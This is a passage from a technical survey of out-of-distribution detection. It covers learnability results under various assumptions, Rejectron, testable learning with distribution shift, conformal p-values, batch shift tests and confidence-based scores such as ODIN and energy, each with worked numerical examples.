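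The weakest assumption considered is that no input can come from both distributions, and it does not suffice even for non-uniform learning. Suppose the ID inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and every OOD input is 2. The algorithm almost certainly stops within some number $M$ of examples. Now cut a gap much shorter than $1/M$ out of the interval, move the missing probability to the point 3, and let every OOD input be a single point $y$ inside the gap. If $M$ is 100 and the gap has length 1/10,000, the algorithm receives the same 100 examples as before with 99% probability. It will therefore accept $y$ about as often as it did when $y$ was an ordinary ID input.

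If the algorithm's expected risk is at most $\lambda$ in every domain, it can accept each $y$ with a probability of at most about $\lambda/\pi$. Since $y$ could be anywhere in the interval, the algorithm then rejects on average at least a share $1 - \lambda/\pi$ of the uniform ID inputs, so $\lambda \geq (1-\pi)(1-\lambda/\pi)$, which simplifies to $\lambda \geq \pi(1-\pi)$. When a tenth of the inputs are unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 9%, compared with 10% for a detector that accepts everything.

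The argument bears on a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that compatibility guarantees learnability whenever the family of detectors is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. As a counterexample, Garov and Chaudhuri offer the detectors that accept all of $[0,1]$ except one point, a family with a VC dimension of 1. However, they state the compatibility condition for each domain separately, whereas the original condition requires one detector to work for all the OOD distributions that share an ID distribution. In their construction the OOD point may lie anywhere in the gap, and no detector in the family excludes more than one point, so the original condition fails and the construction does not refute the conjecture. The counterexample does work if the OOD point is always the middle of the gap and every detector also accepts the point 3. Each ID distribution then has its own perfect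 detector, but the gap can be too short for the training data to provide any information about which point to exclude.

### A guaranteed gap

Suppose that every OOD input lies more than a known distance $t$ from every possible ID input. The cautious rule then accepts exactly the points within $t$ of a training example, because only those points are certain not to be OOD.

Let the ID inputs lie somewhere in an interval of length 10, and let $t = 1$. Divide the interval into 10 cells of length 1. One training example in a cell is enough for the detector to accept the whole cell, because no two points in it are more than 1 apart. A false alarm can only occur in a cell without any training examples. By the same calculation as for the control panel, the expected share of ID inputs in such cells is at most

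$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i (1-p_i)^n \leq \frac{10}{e\,n},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of ID inputs in cell $i$. With 74 examples the bound is 4.97%. It holds however the ID inputs are distributed over the interval, and the detector accepts no OOD inputs at all. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a general version with looser constants. For this interval it calls for about 2,400 examples, though it promises more, namely false alarms below 5% with a probability of at least 95% and not just on average.

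The calculation requires knowing the length of the interval. Without a known bound on the ID support, detection with a gap is learnable only non-uniformly. The algorithm first draws enough examples to find a region that holds nearly all the ID data. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 5%, 148 examples are enough for this step. It then covers that region as before, but the number of further examples needed depends on the region's size.

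A no-free-lunch theorem shows that no algorithm can have a sample size fixed in advance that suffices for every case. Points spaced $2t$ apart on an infinite line can be divided between the ID and OOD supports in any way and still satisfy the gap. Suppose 200 of 300 such points are randomly chosen to be ID, the other 100 are OOD, and the algorithm receives 100 ID examples. At least 100 ID points remain unseen, and the algorithm cannot distinguish them from the 100 OOD points. Accepting all unseen points accepts every OOD input, while rejecting them all wrongly rejects at least half of the ID inputs. The guaranteed risk therefore cannot fall below $\min\{\pi, (1-\pi)/2\}$, and the same construction works for any fixed sample size.

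### From an interval to photographs

When inputs have $d$ coordinates instead of one, the distance between two inputs can be defined as the largest difference in any coordinate. A cube with sides of length 10 then has $10^d$ cells, and keeping the bound on false alarms at 5% takes about $7.4 \times 10^d$ examples.

| Coordinates | Cells | Examples for a 5% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 7,358 |
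| 6 | 1 million | 7.4 million |
| 3,072 (a 32 by 32 color picture) | $10^{3072}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{3072}$ |

The last row, which assumes a gap of a tenth of the color range, is a worst case. Only cells that contain ID inputs matter, and photographs occupy very few of the cells in the cube, partly because neighboring pixels tend to resemble each other. If pictures of cats and dogs varied in only six independent ways, they would occupy closer to a million cells than $10^{3072}$. But the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor guide to meaning. When a cat moves its head slightly, some color values change by far more than a tenth of their range, so a second photograph of a familiar cat can fall outside every accepted cell.

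Many detectors therefore measure distance between features instead. A network trained to classify cats and dogs should learn to ignore the position of a cat's head and keep what distinguishes the two animals, which should leave fewer directions for the training data to cover. Garov and Chaudhuri say that ID and OOD data are generally separated in the feature space of a suitably trained network, and that distance-based methods rely on this separation.

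Even if in-distribution and OOD images have disjoint supports, a detector that uses a network's features needs those supports to remain disjoint in feature space. Training a network only to distinguish cats from dogs does not require it to preserve the differences between foxes and dogs. If it gives a fox and a dog the same features, the supports overlap in feature space, and no detector that sees only the features can separate the two animals. Using fewer dimensions makes the number of examples needed practical, but the developer then has to assume a gap in a space that was learned for another purpose. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that different assumptions about the OOD distribution also lead to different ways of reshaping a network's features.

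### Smooth densities and convex supports

Garov and Chaudhuri also study domains in which OOD inputs may come arbitrarily close to the ID data. Their conclusions for these domains, and for domains with a gap between the two, are as follows.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than $t$ apart | Yes | With a known bound on the size of the ID support |
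| Disjoint supports, Hölder-continuous ID or OOD density | Yes | With a known bound on the size of the ID support |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, ID distribution with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a bound |

A density $f$ is Hölder continuous if $|f(x) - f(y)| \leq C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$ for fixed constants $C$ and $\gamma$, which the algorithm must know. This limits how steeply the density can rise. If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, a density that is smooth in this sense must be small near the other distribution's support. When the OOD density is smooth, few OOD inputs can lie very near an ID input, so the algorithm can accept small neighborhoods of its training examples. When the ID density is smooth, few ID inputs can lie near the OOD support,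 so the algorithm can reject thinly populated regions with few false alarms. For example, suppose the ID density rises in a straight line from 0 at either end of $[0,2]$ to 1 in the middle. Rejecting everything within 0.1 of the ends then raises a false alarm for only 1% of ID inputs.

If the support is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, the cautious rule can accept the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex set that contains them. In one dimension, this is the interval from the smallest example to the largest, and it leaves out on average $2/(n+1)$ of a continuous ID distribution, or 5% with 39 examples. In the plane, the rule can fail. If 99% of the ID inputs are spread along the edge of a disc and the rest lie inside it, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge at only finitely many points, so it misses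 practically all of the 99%. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this case out, since an edge has no area. But the distribution can still be concentrated in a very thin ring, and the thinner the ring, the more examples the hull needs, so no fixed sample size works for all rings.

### A family that contains the right detector

Another way to narrow the problem is to assume that a known family contains an error-free detector, without saying how far away the OOD inputs are. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this as learning from positive examples alone, a model from the 1980s that includes OOD detection with one known class. By an older theorem, an algorithm that may return any set of inputs can succeed uniformly if and only if the collection of finite intersections of the family's members has finite VC dimension.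 The successful algorithm accepts only inputs that every detector consistent with the training data accepts, which is the same caution as in the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure.

Intervals pass this test because the intersection of two intervals is again an interval. Detectors that accept one side of a straight line in the plane fail because, although their VC dimension is only 3, their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. Detectors that leave out a single point of $[0,1]$ have a VC dimension of 1, but they also fail because their intersections can leave out any finite set of points.

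The new results concern algorithms that must return a member of the family, as happens when a developer trains a network of fixed shape. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this restriction changes which families are learnable for detection, although it does not in ordinary supervised learning. They show that a family is learnable under the restriction exactly when it meets two conditions. First, it must have a finite VC dimension. Second, for every tolerance $\eta$ and every training sample, there must be a list of detectors in the family, all consistent with the sample, such that for any input not certain to be ID, at most a fraction $\eta$ of the detectors accept it. The length of the list may depend on $\eta$ but not on the sample. An algorithm that picks a detector from the list at random is then unlikely to accept any particular OOD input.

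For some families, only a randomized algorithm of this kind works. Some families also cannot be learned by any deterministic rule that just picks a detector that fits all the training examples. A finite VC dimension is not enough even for non-uniform learning. However, Ben-David and colleagues cite methods that can learn every family of finite VC dimension if the unknown distribution meets a mild smoothness condition.

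### Which assumptions a developer can check

Some of the assumptions hold by design. Color values in a digital picture lie between 0 and 255, so the ID support is bounded. Other assumptions are false, such as that the support of cat photographs is convex in pixel space. The average of two cat photographs is a double exposure, which cameras rarely produce.

The smoothness of the ID density is harder to judge. A sample can make smoothness plausible, but 100 examples are too few to detect a gap of length 1/10,000, and the proof against disjoint supports relies on such gaps.

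The gap $t$ concerns a distribution that nobody has sampled, so more ID data provide no information about it. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a similar result about instability in dynamical systems. Two systems can behave identically under all the conditions that the baseline data cover, while a force that acts only under other conditions drives one of them out of tolerance. The observed data have the same distribution for both systems, even if the data include the new conditions but not the resulting behavior. Some assumption must therefore connect the two settings.

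A developer can still try to refute the assumption. A picture of a fox within distance $t$ of a possible picture of a dog would show that $t$ is too large, but finding only foxes farther away does not prove the gap, since pictures of lynxes may be closer. Monitoring the detector's scores after release does not prove it either. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that, under a mild condition, different input distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of a single score. A test based on that score then flags the changed inputs no more often than the original ones.

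If $t$ is too large, the additional data that reduce false alarms can also make the detector more likely to accept OOD inputs. Suppose the ID inputs are uniform on $[0,10]$, the detector uses $t = 1$, and the OOD inputs all equal 10.5. The detector accepts them once a training example falls between 9.5 and 10. The chance of this is 40% with 10 examples and 98% with 74. A smaller $t$ gives some protection, but halving it multiplies the number of cells by $2^d$, so in six dimensions the same bound on false alarms requires 64 times as many examples.

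## Guarantees that use data from deployment

A sample of unlabeled inputs from deployment can replace some of the assumptions that a developer with only ID data has to make. In the argument against disjoint supports, for example, every OOD input was the same point, in a gap too short for the training data to reveal. If a tenth of deployment inputs are OOD, about ten of the first hundred would be the same number, and the developer could reject it.

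### Rejecting inputs on which plausible classifiers disagree

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into the first guarantee that covers arbitrary deployment inputs. Its algorithm, Rejectron, takes $n$ labeled training examples and $n$ unlabeled deployment inputs. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set of inputs on which to use it, and abstains on all other inputs.

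The guarantee assumes that there are two possible labels and that some rule in a known family gives the correct one for every input, both in training and in deployment. If the labels are "cat" and "dog", the guarantee does not cover a fox, because neither label is correct. A fox does have a correct label if the choices are "dog" and "not a dog".

Rejectron works in three steps.

1. Train a classifier $h$ from the family that makes no errors on the training examples.
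2. Search the family for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the still accepted deployment inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the deployment inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose cats fall below some unknown cutoff on a single measurement and dogs fall above it. The training cats measure at most 4, the training dogs measure at least 6, and $h$ puts the cutoff at 5. Of 1,000 deployment inputs, 120 lie between 4 and 5 and 80 lie between 5 and 6. A cutoff at 4 fits the training data as well as $h$ does but disagrees with $h$ on 120 inputs, so with $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the algorithm rejects everything between 4 and 5. It then rejects the other 80 because a cutoff at 6 also fits the training data and disagrees with $h$ on them.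 If only 8 inputs had fallen between 4 and 6, the algorithm would have accepted them all and made at most 8 errors.

The bound on errors follows because the correct rule is itself in the family and fits the training examples. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the deployment inputs while accepting them, the correct rule would disagree with it often enough to prevent the algorithm from stopping. The bound on false alarms follows because the algorithm never rejects a training example, so it seldom rejects new inputs from the same distribution. For a family with VC dimension $d$, Theorem 5.2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm accepts and misclassifies at most a share $2\varepsilon^*$ of deployment inputs and rejects at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of ID inputs, where

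$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1. With $\delta$ at 5% and 10,000 examples of each kind, the theorem bounds errors at 18.7% and false alarms at 9.4%. With a million of each kind, the bounds fall to 2.2% and 1.1%. They shrink roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, more slowly than the $d/n$ of ordinary learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no algorithm can improve on this rate.

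The theorem does not limit how many deployment inputs the algorithm rejects, and no useful theorem could. If every deployment input fell between 4 and 6, the algorithm should reject them all. The rejection rate in deployment is at most the rejection rate on ID inputs plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, but this distance is 1 when their supports are disjoint. A system can therefore satisfy the guarantee in a new environment by rejecting every input.

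A second theorem covers an attacker who knows the training data, $h$ and the algorithm, and chooses the deployment inputs. An attacker who finds one misclassified picture can submit it thousands of times, but the repetition produces the kind of cluster that step 2 picks out. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. Half of the test set consisted of ordinary lower-case letters, and the other half of one misclassified image per letter, repeated 3,000 times with a tiny change to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, which uses only training data to learn when to abstain, had a reported error rate of 76.8% on this test, compared with 0.8% when capital letters replaced the repeated images. A simple method related to Rejectron trains a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs and rejects those that look like deployment inputs. At a suitable threshold, it kept both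 errors and false alarms low on both tests.

The guarantee weakens quickly if no rule in the family is perfect. When the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs in both settings, no algorithm can guarantee that errors in deployment and false alarms on ID inputs both stay below about 3.5%. Step 2 also requires an exact search for the best-fitting rule, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple families.

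### Certifying a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtained algorithms with provable running times by giving up decisions about single inputs. Their learner receives a labeled training sample and an unlabeled test sample. It either rejects the test set as a whole or accepts it and returns a classifier. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

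- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the test distribution is at most $\varepsilon$.
- **Completeness:** if training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The test distribution can be anything, but the learner may reject inputs even when the shift is harmless. A rejection is therefore evidence that the training and test distributions differ, not that the classifier would fail.

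Checking whether two distributions are equal can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Klivans and colleagues compare only the properties that matter for the given family of rules. One of their methods computes moments, which are averages of products of up to $k$ coordinates, and rejects the test set if its moments differ noticeably from those of the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign.

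The method works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, and its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs also nearly agree on the test inputs. To extend this to the correct rule, the proof requires two polynomials, one never above the rule and one never below it, with a small average squared gap between them on the training distribution. The method can quickly learn rules that have such a pair of low degree.

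For halfspaces, which divide the input space with a flat boundary, the running time is polynomial in the number of coordinates $d$ if the boundary passes through the origin and the training distribution belongs to a well-behaved class that includes the Gaussian. For decision trees with $s$ nodes and uniformly random binary inputs, it is $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$. For convex sets under a Gaussian distribution, any such learner needs time $2^{\Omega(d)}$, whereas ordinary learning takes roughly $2^{\sqrt{d}}$. Ignoring constants, that is $10^{30}$ steps compared with a thousand when $d = 100$. These results do not cover photographs or modern neural networks.

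The certificate also depends on $\lambda$, the smallest sum of training and test error rates that any one rule in the family achieves. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labels from deployment. When no rule fits both training and test labels, the certified error grows in proportion to $\lambda$, and Klivans and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. The complexity of this case is still under study. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that hardness results for ordinary learning without a perfect rule do not directly carry over to it.

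*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that rejecting a whole test set is computationally equivalent to picking out individual inputs when the learner must work for every training distribution, even though the first task sounds much easier. The proof converts a learner of the first kind into one of the second. A learner that rejects a set of $m$ test inputs can distinguish such a set from $m$ training inputs. If the training inputs are replaced with test inputs one at a time, some replacement must lower the learner's chance of accepting by at least about $1/m$ of the total drop. That replacement yields a test for a single input that is only slightly better than guessing. The algorithm combines many such weak tests to divide the input space into regions, then abstains in regions that contain almost only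 test inputs.

The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the training distribution, certifying halfspaces is at least as hard as a decades-old problem about learning logical formulas that has no known efficient solution. A learner can avoid this obstacle if it can request the correct label for any input it chooses before it sees the test set.

When the training distribution is known, algorithms that abstain on single inputs have become much faster. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that first trains a classifier, then searches for polynomials whose average, weighted by the classifier's predictions, is much larger on test inputs than on training inputs. The method rejects the inputs on which such a polynomial takes extreme values, then repeats the process. For logical formulas of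 size $s$ on uniformly random binary inputs, this reduces the running time from about $d^{\sqrt{s}}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$. The method also gives a test that accepts or rejects the whole test set and must accept small shifts, which removes one objection to the original definition.

### Catching a set share of novel inputs

The guarantees so far bound a classifier's errors on inputs that have a correct label. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) addresses semantic shift. Its motivating case is a survey of freshwater insects, where some specimens in every new sample belong to species missing from the training set, and biologists may have a good estimate of how many such specimens there are.

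The algorithm needs a clean sample of known species, an unlabeled sample with a share $\alpha$ of novel ones, and any detector that gives each specimen a score. For a threshold $\tau$, let $F_{\mathrm{clean}}(\tau)$ and $F_{\mathrm{mix}}(\tau)$ be the shares of the two samples that the detector flags. The share of novel specimens it catches is then approximately

$$\frac{F_{\mathrm{mix}}(\tau) - (1-\alpha)\,F_{\mathrm{clean}}(\tau)}{\alpha}.$$

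Suppose novel species make up a fraction $\alpha$ = 10% of the mixed sample, and a threshold flags 5% of the clean sample and 14% of the mixed one. Known species make up the other 90% of the mixed sample, so they account for 4.5 of the 14 percentage points. The remaining 9.5 points must come from novel species, so the threshold catches 95% of them. The algorithm picks the lowest threshold that reaches the target, and it needs no labeled novel specimens.

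Theorem 1 states how many specimens each sample must contain for the catch rate to fall short of the target by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$n > \frac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2.$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, this comes to about 7,900 specimens if half of the mixed sample is novel, 315,000 if a tenth is, and 34.6 million if 1% is. Smaller shares require more specimens because the formula divides by $\alpha$, which magnifies sampling errors. The bound is pessimistic, however. In simulations with a target of 98%, samples of 1,000 with a 10% novel share gave an average catch rate of 96.0%. With a 1% share, the rate was 71.0% for samples of 100 and 93.2% for samples of 10,000.

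The guarantee also holds for a poor detector, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. A score that carried no information would have to flag 95% of all specimens to catch 95% of the novel ones. On six standard datasets, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, and they were higher on images.

An upper bound on $\alpha$ is enough for the guarantee if the detector tends to give novel inputs lower scores. In the example, a developer who assumed a share of 20% would estimate a catch rate of only 50% at the same threshold, and would raise the threshold unnecessarily. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, overestimating the share by one percentage point or less raised false alarm rates by 1 to 33.6 percentage points. The guarantee also requires that future novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, so it does not cover a new species that arrives next year.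 For this reason, Liu and colleagues consider it unsuitable for settings with an adversary.

### Controlling false alarms with conformal p-values

A developer with no deployment data and no estimate of $\alpha$ can still control the rate of false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works with any score. The developer sets aside $n$ ID inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and computes for each new input $x$

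$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration inputs with a score of at most } s(x)}{n+1}.$$

Suppose there are 999 calibration pictures of cats and dogs, and the detector flags a new picture if $p(x) \leq 0.05$, which happens when at most 49 calibration pictures score no higher than the new one. If the new picture is also ID, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 50/1,000 chance of being among the lowest 50. The false alarm rate is therefore exactly 5% if there are no ties, for any distribution of ID pictures and any score.

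The calculation does not cover OOD pictures. If 3 calibration pictures score lower than the airplane, its p-value is 0.004 and the detector flags it. If 300 score lower than the fox, its p-value is 0.301 and the detector accepts it. The detector catches 5% of foxes if the score ranks them at random among cats and dogs, and it may catch none if the score ranks them above most dogs. A p-value of 0.301 does not mean that the fox has a 30.1% chance of being ID.

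The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer normally has only one. The standard deviation of the actual rate across sets is about 0.7 percentage points with 999 calibration pictures and about 2.2 with 99. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that keep the rate below the nominal level for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, but the detector then catches fewer outliers. These adjustments don't help if the ID inputs change. If many of the cats in deployment are blurred and the calibration set contains no blurred cats, the detector may flag far more than 5% of ID animals.

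When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms can still be false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It flags the inputs with the $k$ lowest of the $m$ p-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th lowest p-value is at most $\alpha_{\mathrm{FDR}}\,k/m$ and $\alpha_{\mathrm{FDR}}$ is the permitted share. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. But the procedure can flag nothing if the calibration set is too small. With a million inputs, 1,000 of them OOD, and a permitted share of 10%, flagging 1,000 inputs requires p-values of 0.0001 or less. With 999 calibration pictures, no p-value can be lower than 0.001. The developer would need about 10,000 calibration pictures and a score that is lower for the OOD inputs than for practically all of those pictures.

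### What a batch shows that single inputs do not

Suppose half of all ID pictures score below 0.9, but 60% of the pictures in deployment do. A single score below 0.9 is not suspicious, and neither are six in a batch of ten. In a batch of 1,000, however, 600 low scores exceed the 500 expected from ID data by more than six standard deviations. A batch can also reveal a shift when every input in it is ordinary. For example, a service that used to receive as many pictures of cats as of dogs might now receive nine pictures of dogs for every picture of a cat.

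One way to test for this is to pool the p-values of a batch, but they all depend on the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually high scores, every new input looks slightly more anomalous than it is. Bates and colleagues show that this inflates the false alarm rate of Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values. With large samples and a batch three times the size of the calibration set, a nominal rate of 5% becomes 20.5%, and it approaches 50% as the batch grows relative to the calibration set. A two-sample test avoids the problem by accounting for the randomness in both the calibration set and the batch.

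In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the test images with noise, rotations, shifts, zooms or adversarial changes, or removed images of one class. Each detector reduced the images to a few numbers, then tested at a significance level of 0.05 whether these numbers had the same distribution in a batch of test images as in held-out ID images.

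The best detector overall used the ten class probabilities from an ordinary classifier. For each class it applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It reported a shift if any of the ten p-values fell below 0.005, a threshold lowered to correct for running ten tests at once. The table gives the share of simulated shifts it detected.

| Images in the batch | All shifts | Shifts affecting 10% of images | Shifts affecting every image |
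|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 26% |
| 100 | 47% | 25% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 66% | 86% |

Detection rates varied widely between shifts. With 10,000 images, the detector always found strong noise and strong rotations or zooms, but it found weak noise only 10% of the time. Batch tests also struggle to detect shifts that affect few images, because the unaffected images dilute the difference. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors for single outliers may suit that case better. As with a test on a single score, some shifts leave the reduced numbers unchanged, so the method offers no protection against a determined attacker.

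A batch alarm also does not show which images are OOD or whether the classifier's accuracy has dropped. To check accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues train another classifier to distinguish ID images from the new batch, have someone label the images it most confidently assigns to the batch, and test the original classifier on those. Some detected shifts were harmless. In a collection of photographs of objects on a turntable, the tests correctly detected that the new images came from different angles, but accuracy did not drop. The tests also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in the two sets slant slightly differently.

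### The first inputs from a new regime

All of these methods except conformal thresholds need deployment inputs before they can offer any protection. For a service that receives 1,000 pictures a day, a batch test of 1,000 pictures takes a day and may still miss the shift. Collecting the 315,000 inputs in Liu and colleagues' bound for a 10% novel share would take more than ten months, and the mix of novel inputs would have to stay the same throughout. If the distribution changes again, the collection has to start over.

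The delay does no harm if the system can withhold its answers until the batch is complete, as when a laboratory classifies a season's insects in one run. Goldwasser and colleagues also think it is useful to find errors afterwards. A website can run its detector for offensive images once a day and remove those it missed, and doctors can learn from a cluster of unusual lung scans that a new disease has arrived. But a later alarm cannot undo a collision or a treatment already given. A conformal threshold applies even to the first fox, but whether it flags that fox depends entirely on the score.

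## Detectors based on the classifier's confidence

The cheapest scores use numbers that a classifier computes anyway. For each of its $K$ classes it produces a logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The highest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability, or confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used as their baseline score in 2016.

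### Scores computed from the logits

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier gives one picture the logits (2, 1) and another the logits (12, 11). The table shows four common scores, with signs chosen so that a higher score means the picture is more likely ID.

| Score | Formula | Logits (2, 1) | Logits (12, 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\max_k p_k(x)$ | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k(x) \log p_k(x)$ | −0.582 | −0.582 |
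| Maximum logit | $\max_k f_k(x)$ | 2 | 12 |
| Energy score | $\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$ | 2.31 | 12.31 |

Entropy depends on all the class probabilities, not just the highest. With two classes, it ranks inputs the same way as the highest probability does, but with three it distinguishes (0.5, 0.5, 0) from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which have the same maximum.

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size, which the energy score retains. The logarithm of the confidence is the maximum logit minus the energy score. Here it is −0.31 for both pictures (2 − 2.31 for one and 12 − 12.31 for the other), even though their energy scores differ.

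Training does not directly require familiar inputs to have large logits, because adding 10 to every logit leaves the usual training loss unchanged. Whether logit size helps detect unfamiliar inputs therefore has to be tested, and the results are mixed. Li and colleagues report results for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Replacing the maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit lowered the FPR@95 from 66.2% to 54.4% on photographs of textures but raised it from 77.4% to 80.4% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained an ordinary network on only 500 handwritten digits. Its maximum logit had an AUROC of 5.6% against characters from other alphabets, meaning that the unfamiliar characters nearly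 always had larger maximum logits than the digits.

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, changes both the softmax and the picture. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, which gives the score

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}},$$

and it computes this score on a slightly altered picture,

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big).$$

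The alteration moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. Liang and colleagues found that this can raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between the two sets of scores.

With two classes, temperature cannot change which of two pictures ranks higher, because the score always rises with the gap between the logits. With three classes, changing the temperature can reverse the ranking. For example, at $T = 1$, logits of (4, 3, 0) give a confidence of 0.721 and logits of (4, 2.2, 2.2) give 0.751, but at $T = 1000$ the first set gives the higher confidence. At high temperatures the score depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit, whereas at $T = 1$ it depends mostly on the gap between the largest and second-largest logits.

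ODIN's benefit varies with the network. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and five sets of photographs as OOD data, it raised the AUROC by 3.4 to 4.4 percentage points on one architecture but by only 1.1 to 1.5 on another. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from it, though they report that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, tuned ODIN once, on a general collection of images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it then beat the baseline by 0.2 to 1.4 points on four sets of photographs.

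### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that classifiers of a very common kind, ReLU networks, become more confident as inputs become less like their training data. Each unit of a ReLU network computes $\max(0, t)$, whose graph consists of two straight pieces. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$.

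As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the leading logit and the others grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that this happens for almost every direction, provided that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows, a condition they consider very weak for a normally trained network.

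For example, suppose the logits along some direction are $2t$ and $t$. The confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which is 0.731 at $t = 1$ and 0.99995 at $t = 10$. With a temperature of 1,000, the confidence still reaches 0.99995, but at $t = 10{,}000$. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. That is too strong for the energy score and the maximum logit, which rise forever in this example but not in every case. If the logits were $-t$ and $-2t$, the confidence would still approach 100%, but both scores would keep falling and would eventually flag the input.

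The theorem depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centered on the training examples. The bumps approach zero far from every example, so the logits do too, and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

The result does not directly apply to photographs, because color values are bounded, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. It still rules out a general argument that confidence must fall with distance.

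### Certified low confidence

Meinke and Hein changed the architecture so that confidence provably does fall. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), fits two densities alongside the classifier, $\hat{p}_{\mathrm{in}}$ to the ID data and $\hat{p}_{\mathrm{out}}$ to a large collection of sample outliers. Its probability for class $k$ is

$$\hat{p}(k \mid x) = \frac{p_k(x)\,\hat{p}_{\mathrm{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,\hat{p}_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}{\hat{p}_{\mathrm{in}}(x) + \lambda\,\hat{p}_{\mathrm{out}}(x)},$$

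where $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of OOD to ID inputs. When the ID density dominates, the formula returns the classifier's own probability, and when the OOD density dominates, it returns $1/K$. Both densities are mixtures of Gaussian bell curves, and the training procedure keeps the OOD curves at least twice as wide as the ID curves. Far enough from the data, the wider curves always dominate.

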